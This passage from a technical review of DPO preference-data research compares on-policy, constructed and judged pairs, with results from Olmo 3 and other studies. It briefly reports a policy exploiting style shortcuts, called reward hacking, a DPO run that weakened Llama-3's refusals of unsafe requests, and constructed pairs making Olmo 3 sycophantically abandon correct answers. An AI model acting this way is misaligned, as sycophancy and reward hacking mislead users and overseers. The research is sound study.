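This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20% when the chosen answers were strong, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4 when they were weak. The gain with weak answers may be even smaller. The paper gives the weak data a mean chosen score of −4.18, which matches the medium-over-worst pairs, but the baseline of 25.8 is for the low-over-worst pairs. Against the medium-over-worst baseline of 26.7, the gain is at most 1 point.

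Changing only about 4,200 of 41,633 pairs added almost 5 points. The new pairs compared the policy's best answer of eight with an already strong one, so the gap was probably narrower than in the pairs they replaced. Pairs of good, fairly close answers may therefore be valuable when one answer comes from the policy. However, the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to about 56.5.

In a different setup, Pan and colleagues kept good chosen answers fixed and had the current policy write new rejected answers throughout training. They prove that, when β is small, DPO then behaves approximately like SFT on the chosen answers. Early in training, when all pairs have about the same weight, the downward pushes on the rejected answers cancel out on average, because each answer is pushed in proportion to its probability and the probabilities must still add up to 1. This leaves the upward push on the chosen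 answers and a weak pull towards the reference model.

The experiments agree with the proof. Trained on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT, and the two were within 1 point on the other four tests. A developer who already has excellent answers may therefore gain little by adding the policy's own answers as rejected ones. This doesn't apply to frontier pairs, in which both answers come from the policy and a rater decides which one to push down. The downward pushes then fall more often on worse answers and no longer cancel out.

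### Can a policy become better than its chosen answers?

The similarity to SFT partly explains the conflict with delta learning. When the rejected answers come from the policy itself, DPO mostly trains it to imitate the chosen answers, which therefore need to be better than its own. Geng and colleagues took their rejected answers from a weaker model, so lowering the probability of those answers still moved the policy toward better ones.

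Pan and colleagues also argue from a theorem about coverage, which states that a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. If that were true of language models, a policy could never learn to give a better answer than those in its dataset.

However, the proof assumes no generalization between answers, so training can adjust each answer's score without affecting any other, as in a lookup table. In a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters. Taken literally, the theorem would also rule out any improvement on new prompts, including Pan and colleagues' own AlpacaEval results, since the answers to those prompts are not in the data either. The model that wrote 81 bold headings after training on answers with 2 or 3 is another counterexample.

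Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove much the same theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The two papers share two authors. When they tested the theorem by training a real model for one step on a single pair, unrelated answers hardly changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. So the theorem is a fair description of what happens to answers unrelated to the data, but a poor one for better versions of the answers in the data, which matter most here.

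The two studies may also differ in the quality of their chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, after which the gap mattered more. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers kept helping up to the highest level. The two findings would largely agree if most of Pan and colleagues' chosen answers were worse than the policy's own. But Pan and colleagues don't report scores for the policy's ordinary answers, and Geng and colleagues used a different judge, so we can't place the threshold on the reward model's scale.

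The choice of test probably matters too. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, while Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval, where the chosen answer had its clearest advantage. But strong chosen answers were not essential even on AlpacaEval. Geng and colleagues' policy trained on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B scored 36.1, almost the same as Pan and colleagues' 36.5 for best over worst, although the 3B model itself scores only 17.8. This comparison is rough because Geng and colleagues used about six times as many pairs and the two teams sampled answers differently for the test.

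### Moderate gaps between the policy's own answers

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, came close to running the missing version of the 21-dataset study, in which the policy writes every answer. They had four policies, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B, write 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and they scored the answers with a reward model. For each prompt, they kept seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers allow 21 pairings for each of the four policies, so they trained 84 policies in all.

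The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave an AlpacaEval score of 48.2. With the same chosen answers but rejected answers one standard deviation above the mean, the score was 34.6. Changing the rejected answers therefore made a difference of 13.5 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 points in Pan and colleagues' test. This is probably because Xiao and colleagues' close pairs were closer than Pan and colleagues', although the two reward models' scales can't be compared directly.

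Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, a common recipe that gives the widest gap, scored about 3 points below the best pairing. It also tended to work worse as the number of sampled answers grew from 5 to 200. The widest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Perhaps the worst of 200 answers has such obvious faults that the policy learns little from avoiding them.

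If scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of five differ by 2.3. By this rough estimate, ordinary frontier pairs are about as close as the pairs that gave 34.6, and a developer can double the gap by pairing the best and worst of five answers instead of drawing two. None of the 84 policies became worse than it was before training, even with the closest pairs, unlike the policies that trained on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and a slightly smaller model.

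### When both answers become less likely

DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, as long as the rejected one falls more in probability. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their example of preferring "No" to "Never" shows how this happens. A language model represents each word as a vector, and a training step on this pair shifts the model's internal state along the difference between the two vectors. Suppose the first number in each vector measures negation and the second measures some other quality. "No" is at (3, 1), "Never" at (4, −1) and "Yes" at (−6, 0), so the difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2). The push on each word is the dot product of its vector and this difference. Subtracting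 the probability-weighted average push keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

| Word | Probability before | Push | Net change in log-probability (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.1 | −6 | −5.2 |
| Yes | 0.1 | +6 | +6.8 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so training a model away from "Never" also moves it away from negation, and "Yes" gains the most probability. In one test by Razin and colleagues, using OLMo-1B, the probability of the chosen answer, "No", fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01.

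For longer answers, they propose a similarity score, CHES, based on the sum of a model's internal vectors over all the words in an answer:

CHES = (chosen sum · rejected sum) − (chosen sum · chosen sum).

A high CHES score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability tends to lower the chosen answer's probability too. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

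The experiment that made Llama-3 refuse fewer unsafe requests used on-policy pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the label only marked which refusal was better. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the damage and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did, but it discards nearly all the labels. *DPO-Shift* (2025) proposes the milder remedy of weakening the rejected answer's part of the loss.

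Similarity in this sense is different from closeness in quality. Two similar refusals may differ a lot in quality, and two equally good answers from different models may have little in common. Pang and colleagues compared UltraFeedback answers using a separate text-embedding model and found that pairs with a narrower rating gap tended to be further apart in the embedding. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, so displacement there is probably benign in many cases.

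### Hard pairs in fixed datasets

Two studies suggest that DPO works better without the hardest pairs, but they define "hard" differently. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies on half of a dataset and measured their DPO loss on the other half. By this measure, a pair is hard if its label doesn't follow from what the policy learned on other pairs. The gap between the two answers' ratings was not clearly narrower in hard pairs, whether the ratings came from a reward model or GPT-4.

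Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 27.1 for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 24.9 for Llama-3-8B. However, Mistral did worse at maths, scoring 14.5 on GSM8K, against 30.4 with ordinary DPO. The AlpacaEval gain also seems to depend on the evaluation. When Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the method scored slightly below ordinary DPO for both models after correction for length.

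Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs are too difficult for the model being trained, not simply mislabeled. To test this, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset and found that it didn't help. This test is weak because reversing every label corrupts the correct ones while fixing the wrong ones, and at least two of the three hardest pairs they print do have wrong labels. Their comparison of model sizes is more persuasive. When they added pairs in order of difficulty, performance peaked at 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and at 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Much larger models may be able to use most of the hard pairs.

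Pang and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two answers' ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. AlpacaEval scores fell and training slowed as the gap narrowed.

Their method, MixDPO, still uses the closest pairs. It first runs DPO on the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then runs SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. SFT has no rejected answer to push down, so it avoids that cause of displacement.

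| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | |

The gain on AlpacaEval was large, but the Arena-Hard score fell, and a slightly higher threshold removed the length-corrected gain. SFT on all the chosen answers, with no DPO, left the model at 0.3. A short final round of SFT may therefore help for reasons mostly unrelated to close pairs.

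It is also doubtful that displacement makes these close pairs harmful. If it did, other remedies for displacement should help too, but in Pang and colleagues' tests they did worse than ordinary DPO. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave a length-corrected score of 8.1, removing half gave 6.2, and adding an SFT term for every pair gave 4.3. Noisy labels are a simpler explanation, since a rating gap below 0.5 can easily have the wrong sign.

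The close pairs in these experiments are off-policy, because other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers. The policy may have assigned both answers low probability from the start, and nobody rechecked the narrow rating differences by comparing the answers again. The studies give good reason to filter close pairs out of an old public dataset before running DPO, but they are only weak evidence against labeling close pairs of new answers from the current model. A developer can also use such labels to train a reward model, which doesn't assign probabilities to answers and so isn't subject to likelihood displacement.

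## Constructed pairs for reasoning models: Olmo 3 and the follow-up tests

The first delta learning experiments trained models that answer directly. The Allen Institute for AI then used the method in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The family includes a Think version, which writes a long chain of reasoning (a trace) before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

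### When imitation stopped helping

The developers first trained the Think models with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, with traces mostly from two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then tried two ways of training a development version of the 7B model with traces from another strong model, Qwen3 32B.

| Model | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 |
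| Olmo 3 7B development model, after SFT | 70.3 |
| after further SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces | 64.5 |
| after DPO, Qwen3 32B's traces over Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO with the same chosen traces raised seven of them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 32B's traces were worse than those the model had already learned from. This is a little surprising, because Qwen3 32B beat the development model on every test. Different filtering may explain it. For code and precise instructions, the first round of SFT used only traces that had passed automatic checks, whereas the developers filtered the new chosen traces only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities.

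The result supports only part of the delta learning hypothesis. DPO improved the policy, whereas imitation made it worse. But even after DPO, the policy scored about 10 points below the model that wrote the chosen answers, so the result doesn't show that a policy can surpass its teacher.

The developers also had a practical reason to use constructed pairs. Judged pairs like those for Tülu 3 need responses from many models, and few open models produced reasoning traces at the time. The final dataset had 200,000 prompts, each with a trace from Qwen3 32B as the chosen response and one from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected response. The 32B Olmo 3 model trained on all of them and the 7B model on 150,000.

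Long traces also called for a change to the loss. The developers divided each answer's term by its length in tokens, n:

DPO loss = −log σ( (β/n_chosen)·log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − (β/n_rejected)·log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] ).

If each token of a 10,000-token trace becomes more likely by 0.01 in log-probability, the total rises by 100. With ordinary DPO and a β of 0.1, the implicit reward then rises by 10, and the pair almost stops influencing training. With the length-adjusted loss and Olmo 3's β of 5, the reward rises by only 0.05.

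### Gains and losses in the 7B Think model

The table shows the final 7B Think model after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. IFBench, like IFEval, tests precise instruction-following.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
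| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report and lowered the other six. Some of the losses are too small to matter, but the 2-point fall on MATH is probably real, since that score typically varies by only about 0.25 points between runs. Both instruction-following scores also fell in the 32B model.

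The pairs from the two Qwen models may have taught little about following instructions. Of the ten tests in the development experiment, the two models scored closest on IFEval (87.4 and 62.3), and DPO did the most harm there, lowering the trained model's score from 79.7 to 75.2. On the other tests, the size of the gap between the two models only loosely predicted the gain from DPO.

### Redesigning the judged pairs

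The developers had many more generators to choose from for the Instruct model, so they tried to modernize the judged data from their previous model, OLMo 2, by replacing the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and updating the pool of generators. The new data did no better than the old.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | MATH | BigBenchHard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
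| Judged pairs from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged pairs, updated models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| with weak models in every comparison | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| and the worst answer as rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Constructed pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Constructed and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

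Ettinger and colleagues blame the small gap in quality between answers, because most of the newer generators were good. To widen the gap, they took exactly two of each prompt's answers from a list of seven weaker or older models. The judge still compared four answers per prompt, and random selection would have included two or more weak models only about a third of the time. They also used the worst of the four answers as the rejected one. Together, the changes raised the average by 2 points.

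The first update looks like less of a failure when the tests are considered individually. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points over the old data, and the later changes didn't raise it further. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that AlpacaEval scores depend mostly on the quality of the chosen answer. The wider gap helped mainly on the other tests.

With reasoning mode switched off in both Qwen3 models, constructed pairs matched the redesigned judged pairs on average. They were much better for maths but worse for instruction-following, where they left the model below its starting point. Combining the two kinds kept the gain in maths and nearly restored the instruction-following score (IFEval). The combination led constructed pairs alone by 2.8 points, but more than two thirds of that lead comes from BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks. Without that test, the lead is about 1 point.

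None of the datasets in this comparison contained answers from Olmo 3. The pool for the judged pairs included three OLMo 2 models, but these are older models, so their answers were off-policy. The experiment is good evidence that a judge needs answers of clearly different quality when other models write them. It doesn't show how well training would have worked with pairs of fresh samples from Olmo 3, or with the best and worst of several.

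In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on bringing delta learning into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) point out that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar way of making preference data. Geng and Lambert also mention that a model trained on other models' answers may introduce itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

### Length and early stopping

In both kinds of pairs, the chosen answer tended to be longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of them, it was more than 500 tokens longer. For chat prompts and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on maths tests such as AIME, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models.

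The model trained on filtered pairs also performed better after reinforcement learning, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that short answers made better use of the 7B model's 8,000-token answer limit at that stage.

Adding more constructed pairs didn't always improve scores. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising when the other two began to fall. The developers therefore tuned the amount of data as they would the learning rate. The best amount depends on the skill, which partly explains why a single average can hide losses.

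The effect of the prompt mixture was also hard to predict. In one experiment, devoting half the dataset to extra code prompts lowered the score on HumanEvalPlus, a coding benchmark, from 68.5 to 51.7. A code prompt is useful only if the difference between its two answers teaches the model something about code.

### What on-policy training added

Olmo 3's last training stage was reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. Automatic checks scored answers to maths, code and instruction-following prompts, and an LLM judge scored chat answers. The answers were on-policy or nearly so, since the developers let the policy change slightly while it was still writing them.

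In the 7B Think model, this stage raised all six scores that DPO had lowered to above their SFT levels, and IFEval rose from 75.9 to 88.2. The training included about 30,000 prompts with instructions that a program could check, so the model directly practiced following instructions, a skill that the constructed pairs had done little to train. But AIME 2024 and GPQA lost some of their gains from DPO, and LiveCodeBench hardly changed.

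To see whether DPO was still worth doing, the developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model with and without DPO. The figures are averages of ten tests.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the model mostly learned different things from the two stages. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, though, and about a third of the 2.2 points comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the tests. Longer reinforcement learning might also narrow the 2.2-point difference. When the developers extended the 32B model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

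DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution if the policy sometimes produces one. The constructed pairs seem to have let the policy solve more problems, not just solve the same ones more consistently.

These results show that a developer can gain from using both constructed and on-policy data. They don't settle which is better, because the two stages differed in prompts, feedback and algorithm. Comparing models after an early stage is also risky. Geng and Lambert describe a case in which the worse of two SFT models became much better than the other after DPO.

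### Wider gaps in reasoning data

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model with much weaker teachers. The policy, Nemotron-8B, scored 50.8 on AIME 2025. The chosen answers came from s1-7B (20.6) and the rejected answers from s1-3B (5.6). SFT on s1-7B's answers made the policy worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. The gain was similar to that from DPO on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, with correct answers chosen and incorrect ones rejected. This supports the original hypothesis better than the Olmo 3 result does, because the policy improved with a teacher well below its own level in competition maths.

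Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and tried increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. Although all the training prompts were maths problems, maths scores barely improved as the source of chosen answers got stronger, while science and code scores rose steadily. They think the policy was already too good at maths to gain much more.

An LLM judge rated each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether each step followed from the one before. On that quality, the gap between chosen and rejected traces grew from 0.96 when s1-7B wrote the chosen traces to 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did. Lee and colleagues credit this wider gap for the gains in science and code. But the chosen answers also got better, and because the rejected model stayed the same, the experiment can't show whether the gains came from the wider gap or from the better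 chosen answers. Pan and colleagues' results are a reason to take the better answers seriously as an explanation.

Selecting pairs with wide gaps made training more efficient. From 16,500 pairs ranking s1-32B's response above s1-3B's, Lee and colleagues took the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest gap on one quality. Training on the top 1,000 raised accuracy on hard maths by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000, accuracy came within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. Selecting by the coherence of the steps was most consistently the best method, although selecting by the coherence of the overall strategy gave 87% of the same pairs in the top 1,000.

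Lee and colleagues didn't compare these sets with 5,000 random pairs. The model may have stopped improving before it had trained on all 16,500 pairs, as happened for some skills in Olmo 3. Selection also reduces only the training, not the labeling, because the judge rated every trace in the full set five times, for a total of 165,000 ratings.

### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

In the most puzzling result in *Decomposing the Delta*, a model improved at maths after being trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B write all the answers to 3,500 maths problems, then trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised the average on seven maths tests, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 (wrong over wrong) and 73.0 (right over wrong). Training on wrong over right therefore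 gave a gain of at least 0.8 points.

A simple calculation shows how little of the gain seems to depend on the correctness label. Let c be the part of the gain that stays the same when the labels are reversed, and l the part that changes sign. Then

right over wrong: c + l = 1.9

wrong over right: c − l ≥ 0.8

So l is at most 0.55 and c is at least 1.35. If we take these bounds at face value, the label accounts for less than a third of the gain from right-over-wrong pairs.

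Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That could explain a gain from pairs in which both answers are right, if the chosen ones happened to be better reasoned. It explains the reversed pairs poorly, because wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average, and preferring them should teach the policy to reason worse.

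The result is even stranger given how DPO works, because every pair has the same weight at the first step, so reversing all the labels exactly reverses the update. If a small step helps, its reverse should hurt, as happened when Geng and colleagues reversed the labels on their Llama pairs. A gain with both the original and the reversed labels must come from something else, such as a side effect of longer training on these traces.

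The improvement could also come partly from chance or from how Lee and colleagues chose their final models. They picked the best checkpoint from shortly before training converged. If they used the same tests to pick it, that alone would make every run look somewhat better than the starting model. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, and by a rough estimate, randomness in the sampled answers gives each seven-test average a standard error of about half a point. A gain of 0.8 points could therefore be noise, though it is less likely that all four gains are.

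Repeated runs, including some with random labels, would show how much of the gain is real and how much depends on the labels. Until then, the result is a reason not to credit every improvement after DPO to the preferences in the data, but it doesn't show that correctness labels are useless. Nemotron-8B was already strong in maths, and the four datasets each added less than 2 points, so the labels had little room to make a difference. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, a weaker policy gained far more from fresh pairs of right and wrong answers, though they didn't test reversed labels.

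### A pairing that failed

A larger model from the same family is not always a useful teacher. For example, the ZeroSearch pairs, with chosen answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model, made Qwen3-8B worse on MuSiQue, a test of questions that need several searches. Sun and colleagues report a similar failure with pairs from another family, SSRL, in their work on combining weak preference signals.

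ZeroSearch models learn to search by querying another language model, which simulates a search engine and makes the task harder over time. Sun and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the two models' simulators set tasks of different difficulty, so the models learned different habits rather than the same skill to different degrees. Self-play in general can't be the whole problem, because pairs from AceSearcher, a family of models trained through self-play, raised Qwen3-8B's average on seven search tests from 50.7 to 51.9.

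Their successful pairings show how specific such habits can be. Before training, Qwen3-8B checked the information it found on 57% of sampled MuSiQue questions and adapted its searches on 24%. After training on pairs from Search-R1, another family of search models, it checked information on only 5% but adapted its searches on 89%. Pairs from two smaller Qwen3 models had the opposite effect, raising checking to 76% and lowering adaptation to 15%. Both pairings raised the average search score, so neither habit was harmful overall, but the policy had clearly learned more than to imitate the better model.

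Training jointly on four sets of pairs from different families gave an average of 52.8 on the search tests, below the 53.7 from Search-R1's pairs alone. Sun and colleagues reached 58.0 by training a separate small set of weight changes on each family's pairs and then merging them. In Olmo 3, however, mixing constructed and judged pairs directly worked well. Model size doesn't predict which sources will conflict or fail, so a developer would need a short training run on each new pairing to find out.

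## What constructed pairs teach besides quality: style and sycophancy

In most constructed datasets, one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. The two models differ in skill, but also in answer length, formatting and many habits unrelated to skill, and DPO trains the policy on all of these differences. Curci and colleagues studied the effect of style and found that data built this way helped much less than judged data from many models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that constructed pairs made Olmo 3 much more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected.

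### How a habit gives away the label

Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as putting the final answer in bold. The chosen answers' generator uses it with probability p and the rejected answers' generator with probability q, independently of each other. Someone who sees only this feature can still guess the label. If p is larger than q, the best rule is to pick the answer with bold text, and to toss a coin when both answers have it or neither does. This rule is right in

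p(1−q) + ½·[pq + (1−p)(1−q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

of all pairs. If q is larger, the opposite rule works equally well, so in general the accuracy is ½ + |p − q|/2. With p at 80% and q at 30%, it comes to 75%:

| Which answer has bold text | Share of pairs | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 56% | 56% |
| Only the rejected one | 6% | 0% |
| Both | 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 14% | 7% |
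| Total | 100% | 75% |

Several weak clues together can predict the preferred answer well. With three independent features like this, picking the answer that scores higher on most of them is right about 90% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help either, because every new pair contains the same clues.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a difference in style. If the model that writes the chosen responses uses bold more often than the other model in maths and less often in code, their overall rates may be equal. But a policy can distinguish maths from code, so it can still use bold as a clue to which response was chosen within each subject.

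Curci and colleagues argue that a pool of generators weakens these clues, because a model with a given habit sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one. A clue partly remains if better models tend to share the habit, such as writing longer answers.

A shortcut could also slow the learning of quality. Once style alone makes the chosen answer's implicit reward much higher than the rejected answer's, DPO puts little weight on the pair, even if the policy hasn't learned why the chosen answer is better.

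### Single-pair data against judged data

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which an LLM judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with ones from two models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. They did this with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For another dataset, they drew answers from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always preferred the answer from the higher-tier model.

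The table shows changes in the average score, over four tests for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the other policies.

| Policy | Judged answers from many models | One pair of models, mean of five pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
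| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Judged data clearly beat the single pairs for the first four policies. For Mistral, which gained little from any dataset, two of the five single pairs did at least as well as the judged data. Much of the judged data's advantage came from instruction-following. On IFEval, it raised Qwen1.5-4B's score by 13.7 points, while the single pairs left the score unchanged on average. Olmo 3's constructed pairs were also weak on instruction-following.

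The training records fit a shortcut. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward favors the chosen answer, was about 27% higher with single-pair data, although the policies did worse on the tests. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they assume, without measuring it, that the quality gap was the same in both kinds of data. A wider quality gap or cleaner labels would also make pairs easier to order.

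Length was an obvious clue to the chosen answer in the data from three of the five model pairs. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B and 87% of those from the two Gemma models, but in only 55% of the judged pairs. Length can't fully explain why constructed pairs did worse than judged data, because the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and still did much worse.

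Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other clues in answers to GSM8K's maths problems. They recorded 11 features, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols that mark a final answer, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for a second pair, picked as an extreme case. An AUROC of 50% would mean that style is useless as a clue. The results show that a shortcut exists, at least in maths, but they don't measure how much the policies used it, and there is no matching figure for the judged data.

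The dataset from nine models tests the explanation more directly, because it adds variety without adding a judge. It beat the average single pair for three of the four policies, but it closed only about a third of the distance to judged data for Qwen2 and Gemma2, and less for Qwen1.5. Even this improvement may not come from variety, because the new models also changed the quality of the answers and the gap between them. The top tier wrote only chosen answers and the bottom tier only rejected ones, so a policy that could recognize the models could still infer the label.

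A smaller experiment mixed seven models from the original five pairs, which keeps answer quality more nearly constant. The mix also helped three of the four policies, but by less than 0.4 points each, which could easily be chance. So the judge probably contributed more than the number of generators did.

### Why Geng and colleagues found the opposite

Geng and colleagues had matched judged data with a single pair of models. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

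| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data | OLMo 2 1B preference data |
| Generators | Mainly Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
| Sampling | Always the most likely token | Temperature 0.2, without answers that hit the length limit |
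| Length | Chosen answers shorter on average | Chosen answers usually longer, except in OLMo 2 pairs |
| Training | Up to 265,000 pairs, in batches of 32 | 128,000 pairs, in batches of 128 |

The sampling temperature is unlikely to matter, since 0.2 is close to always taking the most likely token. The choice of tests can't explain the conflict either. On IFEval and GSM8K, which both studies used, Tülu gained more than 7 points from the Qwen 2.5 pairs, while OLMo 2 1B averaged a loss of 0.3 and a gain of 0.5 from its single pairs.

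Constructed pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct's average by 5.7 points, but pairs from the same two generators raised the scores of Curci and colleagues' policies by at most 0.7 points, so the choice of generators isn't enough to explain the results.

That makes the policy a likely cause. The successful runs all started from SFT models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas Curci and colleagues used a much smaller SFT model and six finished chat models. Their policies also tolerated less training. With single-pair data, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often caused a sharp drop in scores, so Curci and colleagues extended their search to lower rates. Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B at 10⁻⁶ on similar data, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose slightly.

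For OLMo 2 1B, some of the rejected answers were probably too good. In two of the five pairs they came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the same model, which scores 67.5 on GSM8K against 51.9 for the SFT version. DPO on those pairs pushed the policy away from a better-trained version of itself, and its average fell by 0.4 and 0.9 points. The average also fell by 0.5 points when the rejected answers came from Gemma 2 9B, which is stronger still. It rose slightly with both pairs that used Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model. These declines resemble the harm that Geng and colleagues saw when both answers came from models much stronger than the policy.

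Another possible cause is how the teams treated broken answers. If Geng and colleagues' small models did sometimes repeat text up to the length limit, some of the rejected answers were obviously bad. Curci and colleagues removed answers that reached the limit, which may have removed some of the clearest differences in quality. Neither team trained its policy on the other team's data, the experiment that would separate these explanations.

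### Constructed pairs and giving in to the user

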